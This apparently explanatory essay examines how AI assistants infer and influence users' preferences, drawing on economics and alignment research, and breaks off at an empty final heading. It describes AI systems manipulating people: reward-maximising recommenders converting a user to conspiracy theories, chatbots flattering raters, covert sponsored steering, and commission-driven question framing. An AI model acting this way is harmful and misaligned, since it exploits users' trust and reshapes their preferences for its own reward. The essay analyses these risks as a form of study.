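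The calculation assumes that Ben judges correctly on Monday and makes his mistake on Tuesday night. Suppose instead that he is right at eleven on Tuesday night, when he values sleep at 3, and that when he plans ahead on Monday he multiplies that value by 2.5, perhaps because an early night sounds virtuous and he can't imagine how much fun he will be having. He still picks sleep on Monday, because 2.5 × 3 is 7.5, and still watches on Tuesday, because 4 is more than 3. His choices are the same as before, but steering him to bed now leaves him 1 worse off instead of 3.5 better off.

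Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe the same disagreement in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Some people would trust the earlier choice because nothing was tempting the person when they made it. Others would trust the later one because they think people only properly appreciate a reward when it is in front of them. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write. Ranking the plan above the later choice is therefore a value judgement, perhaps a good one, that the assistant can't get from the data.

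Whether Ben's change of mind shows bias also depends on whether he learned something new. If he expected a dull programme on Monday and finds on Tuesday that it is excellent, his change of mind is no evidence of bias.

### Any wants can fit any behaviour

The day-ahead choice ruled out one alternative explanation but left room for another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some alternative will always remain. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an AI system infers people's goals from their behavior. These methods usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips, which average out over time. Ben makes the same mistake every night, so an AI system using such a method would infer that he doesn't care much about sleep.

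Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. A reward function and a planner fit a person if together they produce what the person does. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data could add nothing.

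Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the two fit, namely one that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. The bedtime user's behaviour therefore fits a love of sleep, a hatred of sleep, or even a desire to collect stamps that the user is very bad at acting on.

Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper's shortfall, meaning how much worse it does than the best it could have done. Whatever the helper does, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

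### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

The paper's main result is that an observer can't separate preferences from mistakes even with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. This answers the obvious objection that nobody believes in the stamp collector, and that scientists always face countless theories that fit their data and simply choose the simplest.

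Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward function and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any pair that fits contains the person's behaviour, since a few more lines of code can run the planner on the reward function and print the result. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
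2. Anyone who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into a fitting pair by adding a few lines, in at least three ways. The person wants nothing, and acts this way regardless. Or the person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation, and always succeeds. Or they want to avoid exactly what they do, and always fail.
3. These pairs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest pair possible, and a preference for simplicity can't rule them out.

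The three pairs have incompatible implications for whether an assistant should nudge the bedtime user. If the user wants nothing, a nudge neither helps nor harms them. If they always do what they want, every successful nudge harms them. If they always do what they want to avoid, every successful nudge helps them.

Similarly, we can take the correct pair of wants and planner, whatever it is, reverse all the wants, and have the planner treat each one as its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

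Whether a pair fits in "a few lines" depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. The proof is limited to languages that can express these operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the correct pair is longer than the silly ones. Their reason is that a faithful account of someone's mistakes needs a great deal of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what a mistake is. When researchers presented participants with Allais's choices, the ones that caught out Savage, the participants disagreed about which response was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The argument that the correct pair is longer is plausible rather than conclusive, but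 the result about opposites doesn't depend on it.

Still, people read one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what a mistake looks like, which they call normative assumptions. The theorem therefore shows that anyone who knows a user's preferences is relying on something besides the user's behaviour, not that those preferences are unknowable. A language model has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing, and would dismiss the stamp collector as quickly as a person would. The assumptions are less help in choosing between Ada and Ben, because both are ordinary people.

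Knowing how someone reached a decision would help separate their preferences from their mistakes. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently, and she stays in with a hand that almost nothing can beat. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob, have wrongly judged from his confidence that he will win, and be betting so that he wins more. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see which calculation it ran. With a human Alice, we would first have to work out what her brain activity meant, which is another problem of interpretation.

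### Ranking only what a person never contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel avoid the problem by judging what is better for people from their choices alone. In their view, a person's choices deserve respect because that person made them, whether or not they reveal a deeper goal. Their rule is that x is better for someone than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x when y is available and sometimes y when x is available, the rule doesn't rank them.

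The mugs that students valued at $3.12 if they didn't own one and $7.12 if they did show how the rule works. Suppose the same student would give both prices. This student would choose the mug over $3 whether or not they already owned it, so the rule ranks the mug above $3. They would choose $8 over the mug in both cases, so the rule ranks $8 above the mug. Between the two prices, the choice depends on ownership, so the rule doesn't rank the mug against the money. This unranked range shrinks as a person's choices become more consistent, and for a perfectly consistent person the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

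The rule also works when preferences are circular. Thoma's flat-hunter picks D over C, E over D and C over E. If we also know that they would pick C when shown all three, the rule ranks C above E, because they never pick E when C is available, and E above D, because they never pick D when E is available. It leaves C and D unranked, because they sometimes pick each over the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the resulting ranking is never circular, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. They also prove that no other rule can make more comparisons without overruling some of the person's choices.

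For the bedtime user, though, the cautious rule doesn't help the assistant choose between bed and videos. The user picks bed a day ahead and videos at eleven, so the rule ranks neither above the other. If the user always prefers the same videos without adverts, the assistant can safely skip the adverts, but that doesn't help with bedtime. More generally, if a person would choose an option in at least one of the circumstances that count, the rule never ranks another available option above it. Anyone who wants to use the rule to justify steering people away from such a choice must first argue that the choice shouldn't count.

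Bernheim and Rangel allow such arguments. An analyst may, for instance, exclude choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but should say so and give reasons. If the analyst excludes the choice made at eleven, bed ranks above videos, while excluding the choice made the day before reverses the ranking. The analyst also has to decide which features of a situation are "ancillary", meaning that they may affect the choice but don't change what the options are worth. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that nothing in a person's preferences determines which conditions are ancillary, so these corrections depend on value judgements from outside. The objection is right, but it isn't new to Bernheim and Rangel, who take the set of relevant choices as given and ask only what follows from it.

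### What pension defaults reveal

It is possible to learn more by assuming more and by asking about groups instead of individuals. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider cases where each person chooses once, under one of two presentations. Suppose 70 percent of employees join a pension plan when enrolment is the default, and 30 percent join when they have to sign up. The method rests on four assumptions:

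- The default doesn't change whether the pension is better for an employee.
- The employees who faced one default are like those who faced the other, as they would be if a lottery had assigned them.
- Employees who would make the same choice under both defaults prefer what they choose.
- Nobody acts against the default, joining only when they have to sign up and leaving only when they are already in.

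The 30 percent who sign up unprompted would then stay in if their employer enrolled them, so 30 percent always enrol. The 30 percent who opt out when enrolment is the default would stay out if they had to sign up, so 30 percent never enrol. The remaining 40 percent follow the default. Of the 60 percent who choose consistently, half prefer the pension.

This inference depends heavily on the assumption that nobody acts against the default. The same figures would arise if 70 percent of employees followed the default and the other 30 percent always did the opposite. In that case nobody would choose consistently, and nobody's preferences could be inferred from the figures.

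Even with all four assumptions, the share of employees who prefer the pension could be anywhere from 30 percent, if none of the default-followers want it, to 70 percent, if all of them do. To narrow this range, we have to assume something about the preferences of the 40 percent who follow the default. Goldin and Reck show how much the estimate depends on this assumption, using data from the company where automatic enrolment raised participation from 49 to 86 percent. Of its employees, 49 percent always enrol, 14 percent never do and 37 percent follow the default. Among those who choose consistently, 78 percent prefer the pension.

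| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer the pension | Share of all employees who prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as employees who choose consistently | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they follow the default because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

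The simplest assumption, that everyone wants the same thing, looks doubtful. In groups that chose more consistently, more employees preferred the pension, which suggests that default-followers want it less. Default-followers may instead have no preference to find, as critics of the inner rational agent might say. The calculation would then cover only the employees who chose consistently.

A change that makes people pay more attention, such as a simpler form, could provide new evidence about their preferences, provided it doesn't change what they want. In a hypothetical example about online privacy, Goldin and Reck suppose that such a change raises the share of people who choose consistently from 75 to 95 percent. Before the change, 53 percent of the consistent choosers prefer to share their data. Among the people who become consistent because of it, only 25 percent do. The second figure shows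 what some of the people who had followed the default prefer.

When enrolment was the default, the 14 percent of employees who opted out showed what they wanted. The 86 percent who stayed in include both people who would have joined anyway and people who would not. Because these figures are shares of a group, an assistant can't tell from them which kind any particular employee who stayed in is.

An assistant could vary the default for one user over many evenings, letting the next video start automatically on some nights and not on others. A user who watches on both kinds of night would count as preferring the videos. But Ben may well do that because his present bias affects him whether or not the next video starts automatically. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method removes mistakes caused by the presentation they study but treats any mistake people make under both presentations as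 a preference.

### How viewing can rise while welfare falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when a company overlooks this problem. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy but observes only how long they stay, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

The model divides each user into an impulsive part and a considered part. After each item, such as a video, there is a probability q that the considered part wants to continue. Once that part has had enough, it gains nothing from further items. There is also a probability p that an item hooks the impulsive part, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness", after snacks that make people want one more. Each item has an average value,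 here called a, and takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth 1. On average, then:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

considered welfare = (a − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line comes from the items the user wanted, and the second from those the user sat through after having had enough. These extra items lengthen the session but reduce welfare.

If a = 3, q = ½ and there is no moreishness, the user watches two videos on average. Each is worth 2 more than the alternative, so the user's welfare is 4. If the platform then changes its selection of videos and sessions get longer, the new videos could be more moreish (p rises), or they could hold the user's considered interest for longer (q rises).

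| Average session length | Welfare if moreishness caused the increase | Welfare if considered interest caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 items (starting point) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 items | 3 | 6 |
| 5 items | 1 | 10 |
| 6 items | 0 | 12 |

The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which column it is in. If moreishness is the cause, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches ⅘ and welfare falls to zero. Beyond that point, the considered part of the user expects to lose from every visit, so the user suddenly quits after a steady rise in engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the selection that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

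Some increase in moreishness can make the user better off if the more gripping videos are also more valuable. Viewing time can also mislead in other ways. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest until they have learned what they came for, when one short video would have taught them the same. An assistant that spread a simple answer over ten messages would look successful for a similar reason.

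An independent tool that reordered the videos purely for the user's benefit would face the same problem, because it would work from the same records. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also depends on an assumption that the records can't supply. They count only what the considered part of the user values, and treat the impulsive part as an obstacle. They say so openly, and most people would probably agree with them about someone who can't stop scrolling. But someone who thought that Ben judged best at eleven o'clock would measure his welfare differently.

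### What other evidence adds, and what it assumes

An assistant can collect better evidence than viewing time, including choices made in advance, stated regrets and commitments such as a lock on the video app. The theorem still applies to this evidence, because answering a question and accepting a lock are also behavior. But each kind of evidence supports a conclusion about preferences if we add a particular assumption, and some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than the claim that every choice is right.

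| Evidence | What it suggests | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The user picks an early night a day ahead | They value the sleep more than the videos | The plan counts for more than the later choice, and the user foresaw what the evening would be like |
| The user regrets staying up | Staying up was a mistake | The user weighs the evening better afterwards than at the time |
| The user accepts a lock | They want protection from their own later choice | The user who accepts the lock has the authority to bind the user at eleven |
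| The user meant to watch two videos and watched five | The last three were unwanted | The intention was right, and nothing they learned while watching changed it |
| The user leaves after a reminder to take a break | Impulse was keeping them there | The break restored their judgement, and didn't simply annoy them |

Regret is the easiest of these to collect badly. Besides the doubt about Joe's regret at the mirror, the timing of the question can bias the answers. If the assistant asks only after late nights, it will hear only about the downsides of staying up. It should also ask after early nights, when the user may be sorry to have missed the end of a film. Developers who train assistants on ratings that users give later make much the same assumption about hindsight.

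Commitments are stronger evidence because the user gives something up to make them. Ada has no reason to accept a lock, which would only keep her from watching on evenings when she is right to watch. Ben has a reason, since he would be better off in bed whenever the videos are worth between 3 and 7.5 to him. But a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance. Ben might not realise that he is present-biased, or he might want to stay free for the rare evening when the videos are worth 8 and he should stay up. He might also accept a lock only because the assistant recommended it.

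Kleinberg and colleagues suggest signs that a company could look for across many users. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit or more people add break reminders to their feeds, the content is probably becoming more moreish. If automatic play greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but hardly affects viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. They also suggest comparing the time people spend with the time they wanted to spend, but warn against simply minimising the difference, since someone who never visits has no unwanted viewing. All these inferences depend on prior assumptions about how reminders and automatic play affect people.

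Several kinds of evidence together are more convincing than any one of them, because they depend on different assumptions. If the user plans early nights, accepts the lock, doesn't miss the videos after an early night and says at eleven that they ought to be in bed, then anyone who thinks the user truly prefers the videos has to explain away all four. If the evidence conflicts, the assistant can ask the user which should count when their plans and their later choices disagree. The answer is one more piece of behaviour, and it may differ between four in the afternoon and eleven at night. But asking lets the user make the value judgement that the assistant or its developer would otherwise make for them.

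## When the assistant changes the preferences it is trying to learn

What users say they want may depend on what the assistant has already done to them. Suppose the assistant spends three months steering the bedtime user to bed at eleven. The user starts running before work, makes friends at a running club and comes to see late nights as a waste. If the assistant had spent those months suggesting good late films instead, the same user might have joined a film club that meets online at midnight and come to see early nights as dull. If the assistant then asked whether it had made the user better off, the user could sincerely say yes in either case.

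### Approval that follows the nudge

Sunstein recognised this problem in 2017. He imagines Mary, who likes whichever health plan her employer gives her, and Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. Thomas has the operation if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but not if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. Either way, he thinks he is better off. Sunstein concedes that choosing between the two nudges requires looking directly at Thomas's welfare. He also admits it may not be entirely comforting if nudges pass the "as judged by themselves" test by changing what people want, and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where a broken man loves Big Brother.

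The test does worse with people who, unlike Mary and Thomas, had a firm preference to begin with. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a person who would rather remain child-free, but whom the government nudges into adopting. The new parent bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government pushed this person towards something they didn't want, knowing that they would come to want it.

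Becoming a parent is the standard example of what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes their core preferences or life goals. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that asking whether people are better off by their own judgement gives no single answer for these decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think a direct assessment of welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared on one scale. But if it did, the person's own judgement would no longer decide, and respect for that judgement was the main moral defence of nudging.

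### The earlier self and the later self

Pettigrew argues against simply trusting the later self, even though that self has tried the new life and knows what it is like. He adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove the risk. Deborah knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and wouldn't exchange them for the one she would have had later. She will therefore be glad she didn't wait, but this is a bad reason not to wait, because her gladness would come from an attachment that the choice itself created.

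A stricter test would require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. This would block the adoption nudge, but Pettigrew thinks it fails too, and he looks for a test that combines the values a person holds at different times. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, illustrates a drawback of the stricter test. He enjoys phoning friends while driving until some vivid warnings put him off, and afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. If he would have refused the warnings beforehand, the stricter test rules them out, even though they may save his life. Its defenders can reply that what matters is whether he would have approved with full information and no bias. But that reply relies on his purified preferences, so it is open to all the doubts about such preferences.

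Pettigrew also points out that people can be glad of a choice without being glad that someone nudged them into it. The new runner may love the morning runs and still resent being nudged into them. An assistant that asks only "Are you enjoying your runs?" will miss that resentment.

Better prediction doesn't settle whose judgement counts. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI can't make transformative choices rational, partly because the data needed to predict how a person will value such an experience don't exist. This may be too pessimistic, since an assistant could learn from data on millions of parents that most people like this user are glad they had children. But Deborah could be certain that she will be glad and still have no good reason to go ahead.

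Few of an assistant's nudges matter as much as becoming a parent, but several nudges a day could change someone a great deal over a year without any one decision being big enough to make them stop and think.

### Eight ways to score an assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem mathematically. Developers usually train an AI system to earn as much as possible from a fixed reward function, R. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. The total reward is then

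R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + R_θ(step 3) + …

and nobody can calculate it without deciding which θ to use at each step. The decision wouldn't matter if one way of acting were best according to every state the person could reach. Where there is no such way of acting, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each one at +100. For simplicity, doing nothing counts as 0 here. If the developers score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, the first exposure loses 100 and every later one gains 100.

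| Number of exposures | Total if Bob rates each step at the time | Total by Bob's original ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

Over three or more steps, the system gets the most reward by converting Bob, although he would have rejected this at the start. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user is like at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple setting with two cognitive states, where the change is permanent. A system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change a person if it can keep the changed person more satisfied on average than the original one.

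An assistant that maximised the bedtime user's nightly ratings could have the same incentive. Getting the user to bed is difficult and makes their evening less enjoyable. Persuading them to stop worrying about sleep might be easier, and they would then give every evening five stars.

Training a system to predict preferences can have a similar effect. Villiger, drawing on work by Sharadin, describes a film service that recommends something a viewer only moderately enjoys. The service can improve its predictions by learning the viewer's tastes, or it can keep recommending similar films until the viewer likes them, since people tend to grow fond of what they see often. Its accuracy rises in both cases, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the service has learned what the viewer originally wanted.

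Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could choose, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system gains by making Bob easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so a single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile |
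| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system may lock in old preferences, or lead people into lives they will hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them harmfully |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how the person changes | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
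| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring everything later | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which state is correct |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | A single dissenting state can block any action |

Of the objectives, final reward is the closest to asking people after a nudge whether they are better off, and it gives a system the most freedom to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, resembles this objective, and suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

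Initial reward, which counts only the user's original preferences, can also fail, though it seems safer. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it and rates every step of his new life at −10, but the assistant goes on encouraging him because his new ratings don't count.

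ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious. It allows a way of acting only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state they could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. These states include some that only the system could bring about, so the more persuasive an assistant is, the less it may do. If it could make the bedtime user despise sleep, that possible sleep-hating user would have a veto over its reminders. This may be a sensible precaution, but it lets hypothetical versions of the user restrict what the assistant does for the real one.

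"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an assistant that someone consults every day. If it recommends films all evening and never mentions the time, it is still influencing when the user goes to bed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They also assume that the system already knows all the person's possible states and how they change, so the person's ratings in different states would conflict even with perfect data. Still, they are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which ratings count.

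### Piano lessons and conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues observe that good influence can produce the same ratings as the conspiracy theories did. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons instead. He rates the early ones at −100, comes to love playing and rates the rest at +100. He is happy with the result in both cases, so to tell help from manipulation, we have to look at how his preferences changed.

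One difference is whether the new preference depends on false beliefs. Bob's taste for conspiracy theories does, and would probably weaken if he learned the facts, but his love of the piano doesn't. Jonathan's warnings, if accurate, gave him a better idea of the danger he was in. But an assistant can also manipulate people by telling them only some of the truth, for instance by describing everything good about sleep and nothing good about staying up.

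It also matters whether the user has consented to change, as someone does by asking for help becoming a morning person but not by asking for a film. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model cannot directly represent a user's wish to be changed. Consent also means less when the change is transformative, because people can't fully know what they are agreeing to.

Another possible safeguard is to tell users about the manipulation, in the hope that it then stops working, but the evidence is discouraging. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some participants learned in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions,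 it persuaded fewer people (40.7 percent), but only about 15 percent of participants noticed any steering. Choosing a book isn't the same as acquiring new values, but these results suggest that disclosure may also do little when an assistant tries to change a user's bedtime.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes comparing AI influence with a process that most people would consider fair, the deliberative poll. In these polls, randomly selected citizens with differing views discuss policy questions in a structured way, and the organisers survey them before and after. According to the article, an AI system's influence on a user's views should resemble the influence such a poll would have had. This works best for political questions, because organisers have already run more than 150 of these polls. For a personal question, such as when a particular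 user should go to bed, there is no poll to compare with. An assistant could try to imagine what the user would conclude after a long talk with friends who disagree with each other, but it would need to know the user very well to get this right.

None of these tests is sufficient alone, but together they settle the clear cases. If the user asked to change, heard the case for both sides and can easily go back, the assistant has acted much like a good teacher. A user who never asked, heard only some of the facts and would be upset to learn how the change happened has a legitimate complaint, even if they are happy with the result.

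### Users who don't yet know what they want

Many people come to an assistant with no preferences about the features that matter. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that the depth of the grooves in the sole determines what ground they can safely walk on. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that an assistant should help such people form preferences, because asking about grooves won't help if the person has never heard of them.

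Their model of such users, CoPref, divides a product's features into three kinds:

- **Search features**, such as price, where the user can answer a simple question.
- **Experience features**, such as a neckline, where the user has to see some examples first.
- **Credence features**, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell, where the user needs an explanation.

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. Saracay and colleagues checked this by asking 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and answer questions about ten of its features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation.

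CoShop, a benchmark published in June 2026, tests whether AI systems can give this kind of help. It has 300 simulated users, each based on a real customer's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. Each user's target is the last item the real customer bought or rated highly. At the start, the user has preferences about only a few of the target's features, such as about four out of 37 for a fashion shopper. The system talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one based only on the preferences they have formed by then. The attempt succeeds if they pick the target.

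The highest success rate among the five models tested was 56 percent, which GPT-5.2 achieved for clothes. The best rates for films and books were 46 and 20 percent. The models had more difficulty helping users form preferences than searching for items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent when it had to help the user form them. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but often described those examples using features the user had already mentioned. No model volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. Success rates rose when the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones.

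Saracay and colleagues also gave two of the models the customer's earlier purchases or ratings. Both models did worse with this history than without it in all three categories. One of them, GPT-4.1 mini, had done best of all five models for films and books. Newer models may make better use of such records, but the result fits the idea that past behaviour contains little information about preferences a person hasn't formed yet.

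CoShop's most important limitation here is that the simulated user's "constructed" preferences always match the features of the target, whatever the system tells them. If a system described lyocell unfairly, a real shopper might turn against it, but the simulated shopper would still arrive at the view set by the target. CoShop therefore tests whether a system helps people discover a fixed preference, and can't detect a system that plants a new one. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the software that judged which features each message brought up interpreted the systems' questions correctly only 74 percent of the time.

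### How questions steer

Even if the user's tastes are fixed, an assistant can influence which of them the user discovers. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) studies this with a theoretical model in which each question the assistant asks divides the options into groups. The user doesn't know the value of the individual options, but can sense the average value of each group and picks the highest. The assistant then divides that group, and so on until one option is left.

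Suppose a user values a meal at the Thai restaurant at 10, the Italian at 6, the burger bar at 1 and the salad bar at 0. An assistant that earns a commission from the Italian restaurant asks, "Would you like Italian, or something else?" The other three average about 3.7, so the user chooses Italian. If it had asked, "Would you like Thai, or something else?", the others would have averaged about 2.3 and the user would have chosen Thai. The assistant's choice of question therefore leaves the user with a meal they value 4 units less, although the assistant told no lies and the user answered honestly.

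No series of questions will get this user to the burger bar. The average value of the remaining options never falls from one question to the next, so the user can't end up with an option worth less than 4.25, the average of all four. But for the same reason, the user never regrets an earlier answer. If the assistant asked afterwards whether it had helped, they would say yes, because they started with an average of 4.25, ended up with an option worth 6 and never found out about the one worth 10.

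An assistant that knew all the user's values could get its own favourite among the above-average options chosen by asking a single question. One that doesn't know them may do almost arbitrarily badly if it always makes its suggestions in the same order. Banchio and colleagues prove that it can guarantee itself, on average, at least 1/(n − 1) of what it could have earned with full knowledge, where n is the number of options, by choosing its suggestions at random with suitable probabilities. With four restaurants, that is a third. Personal data would presumably bring it closer to the full amount, so the knowledge that would let an assistant find this user the Thai restaurant would also help it steer them to the Italian one.

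In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio says that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that this matters for regulation, where there are calls for full transparency. In the model, however, the fragile part is the platform's ability to achieve its goal. Banchio and colleagues allow for that goal to be a good one, such as safety or fairness. But if the goal is to earn a commission, users have no reason to protect the platform's ability to achieve it. A company could also publish its goals and still vary its questions.

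Real users are less passive than the user in this model. They can ask for a full list or say they feel like Thai food. The model shows how questions could affect someone who only answers them, but it doesn't measure how assistants affect real people.

### A budget for changing people

If assistants can't avoid influencing preferences, perhaps developers should limit the influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) takes this approach. It divides a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Under this approach, an AI system would still try to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

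1. **Inner coherence:** the layers should not conflict too much.
2. **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not be too dissatisfied with the outcome when they look back on it.
3. **Bounded influence:** the system should not change preferences too much or too quickly, compared with some baseline.
4. **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
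5. **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

To measure coherence, Kanwal and Tran compare what the layers recommend at each moment. If D is the amount of disagreement, the constraint is

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

where γ can give later conflict less weight and ε is the most conflict allowed. One measure of disagreement they suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in its usual form is 0 when two layers agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the bedtime user's short-term wants would choose videos 90 percent of the time, while their values would choose videos 10 percent of the time. The divergence is then 0.53. An assistant can bring it down to zero in two ways.

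| What the assistant changes | Short-term wants choose videos | Values choose videos | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| The user comes to enjoy early nights | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| The user stops caring about sleep | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Both changes score equally well on the measure. Kanwal and Tran would presumably prefer the first, because they describe coherence as bringing everyday choices into line with a person's identity and values, but their formula doesn't include that ranking. The other constraints don't clearly distinguish the changes either. Both move one layer by the same amount, so a limit on influence could allow both or forbid both. The user may endorse either result, because Kanwal and Tran evaluate endorsement from the person's final preferences, which the assistant has helped to shape. The user can also stop minding late nights while still having accurate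 beliefs about their effects.

Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance ε as the amount of conflict a system may cause, but the formula counts all conflict, including what was there before. If γ is 1, the conflict over thirty ordinary nights adds up to about 16. The assistant can leave the user alone if ε is 20, but if ε is 10, it has to change the user to comply with the rule.

Coherence probably doesn't deserve this much authority, since fanatics can be very coherent. Someone who grew up believing that family comes first, and now wants a career on another continent, may feel conflicted for years. That conflict may be how they work out what they value, and a system that had to keep it below a limit might end it too soon. Persistent conflict still matters because it often makes people unhappy, but it is a better reason to raise the subject with someone than to resolve the conflict for them.

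The limit on influence is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to decide which self is right. But its present form has a loophole, because it compares the preferences a person would have on average with and without the system. An assistant equally likely to push a user towards early nights or late ones would change the user a great deal either way, but the average could stay the same and the measure would then show no influence.

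Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, the layers, the measures of distance and the baseline for others to decide, and say these choices involve value judgements. They suggest the baseline could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have been without any intervention isn't enough when their existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

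A company that sets its own limit on how much its assistant may change users may profit from a generous one. A regulator has no such interest, but doesn't know the individual and would have to choose one limit for many people. The user is the obvious person to set the limit, and could do so before the assistant starts. But if they could never revise it, their earlier self would have permanent control, as in Derek's case, and if they could revise it at any time, the assistant could influence that decision. A waiting period might help. A request to loosen the limit would take effect only if the user repeated it some weeks later and the assistant hadn't raised the subject in between.

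## Whether people advised by personalised AI end up better off

Most people would rather sleep well, have company and retire with some savings, so researchers can look for gains like these without first deciding what "true preference" means. They can give some people personalised advice and others something else, then compare the groups on these outcomes. Such trials are still rare. Researchers more often measure whether people like the advice or say they followed it, and an assistant could do well on both measures without making its users better off.

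### Twenty minutes of advice

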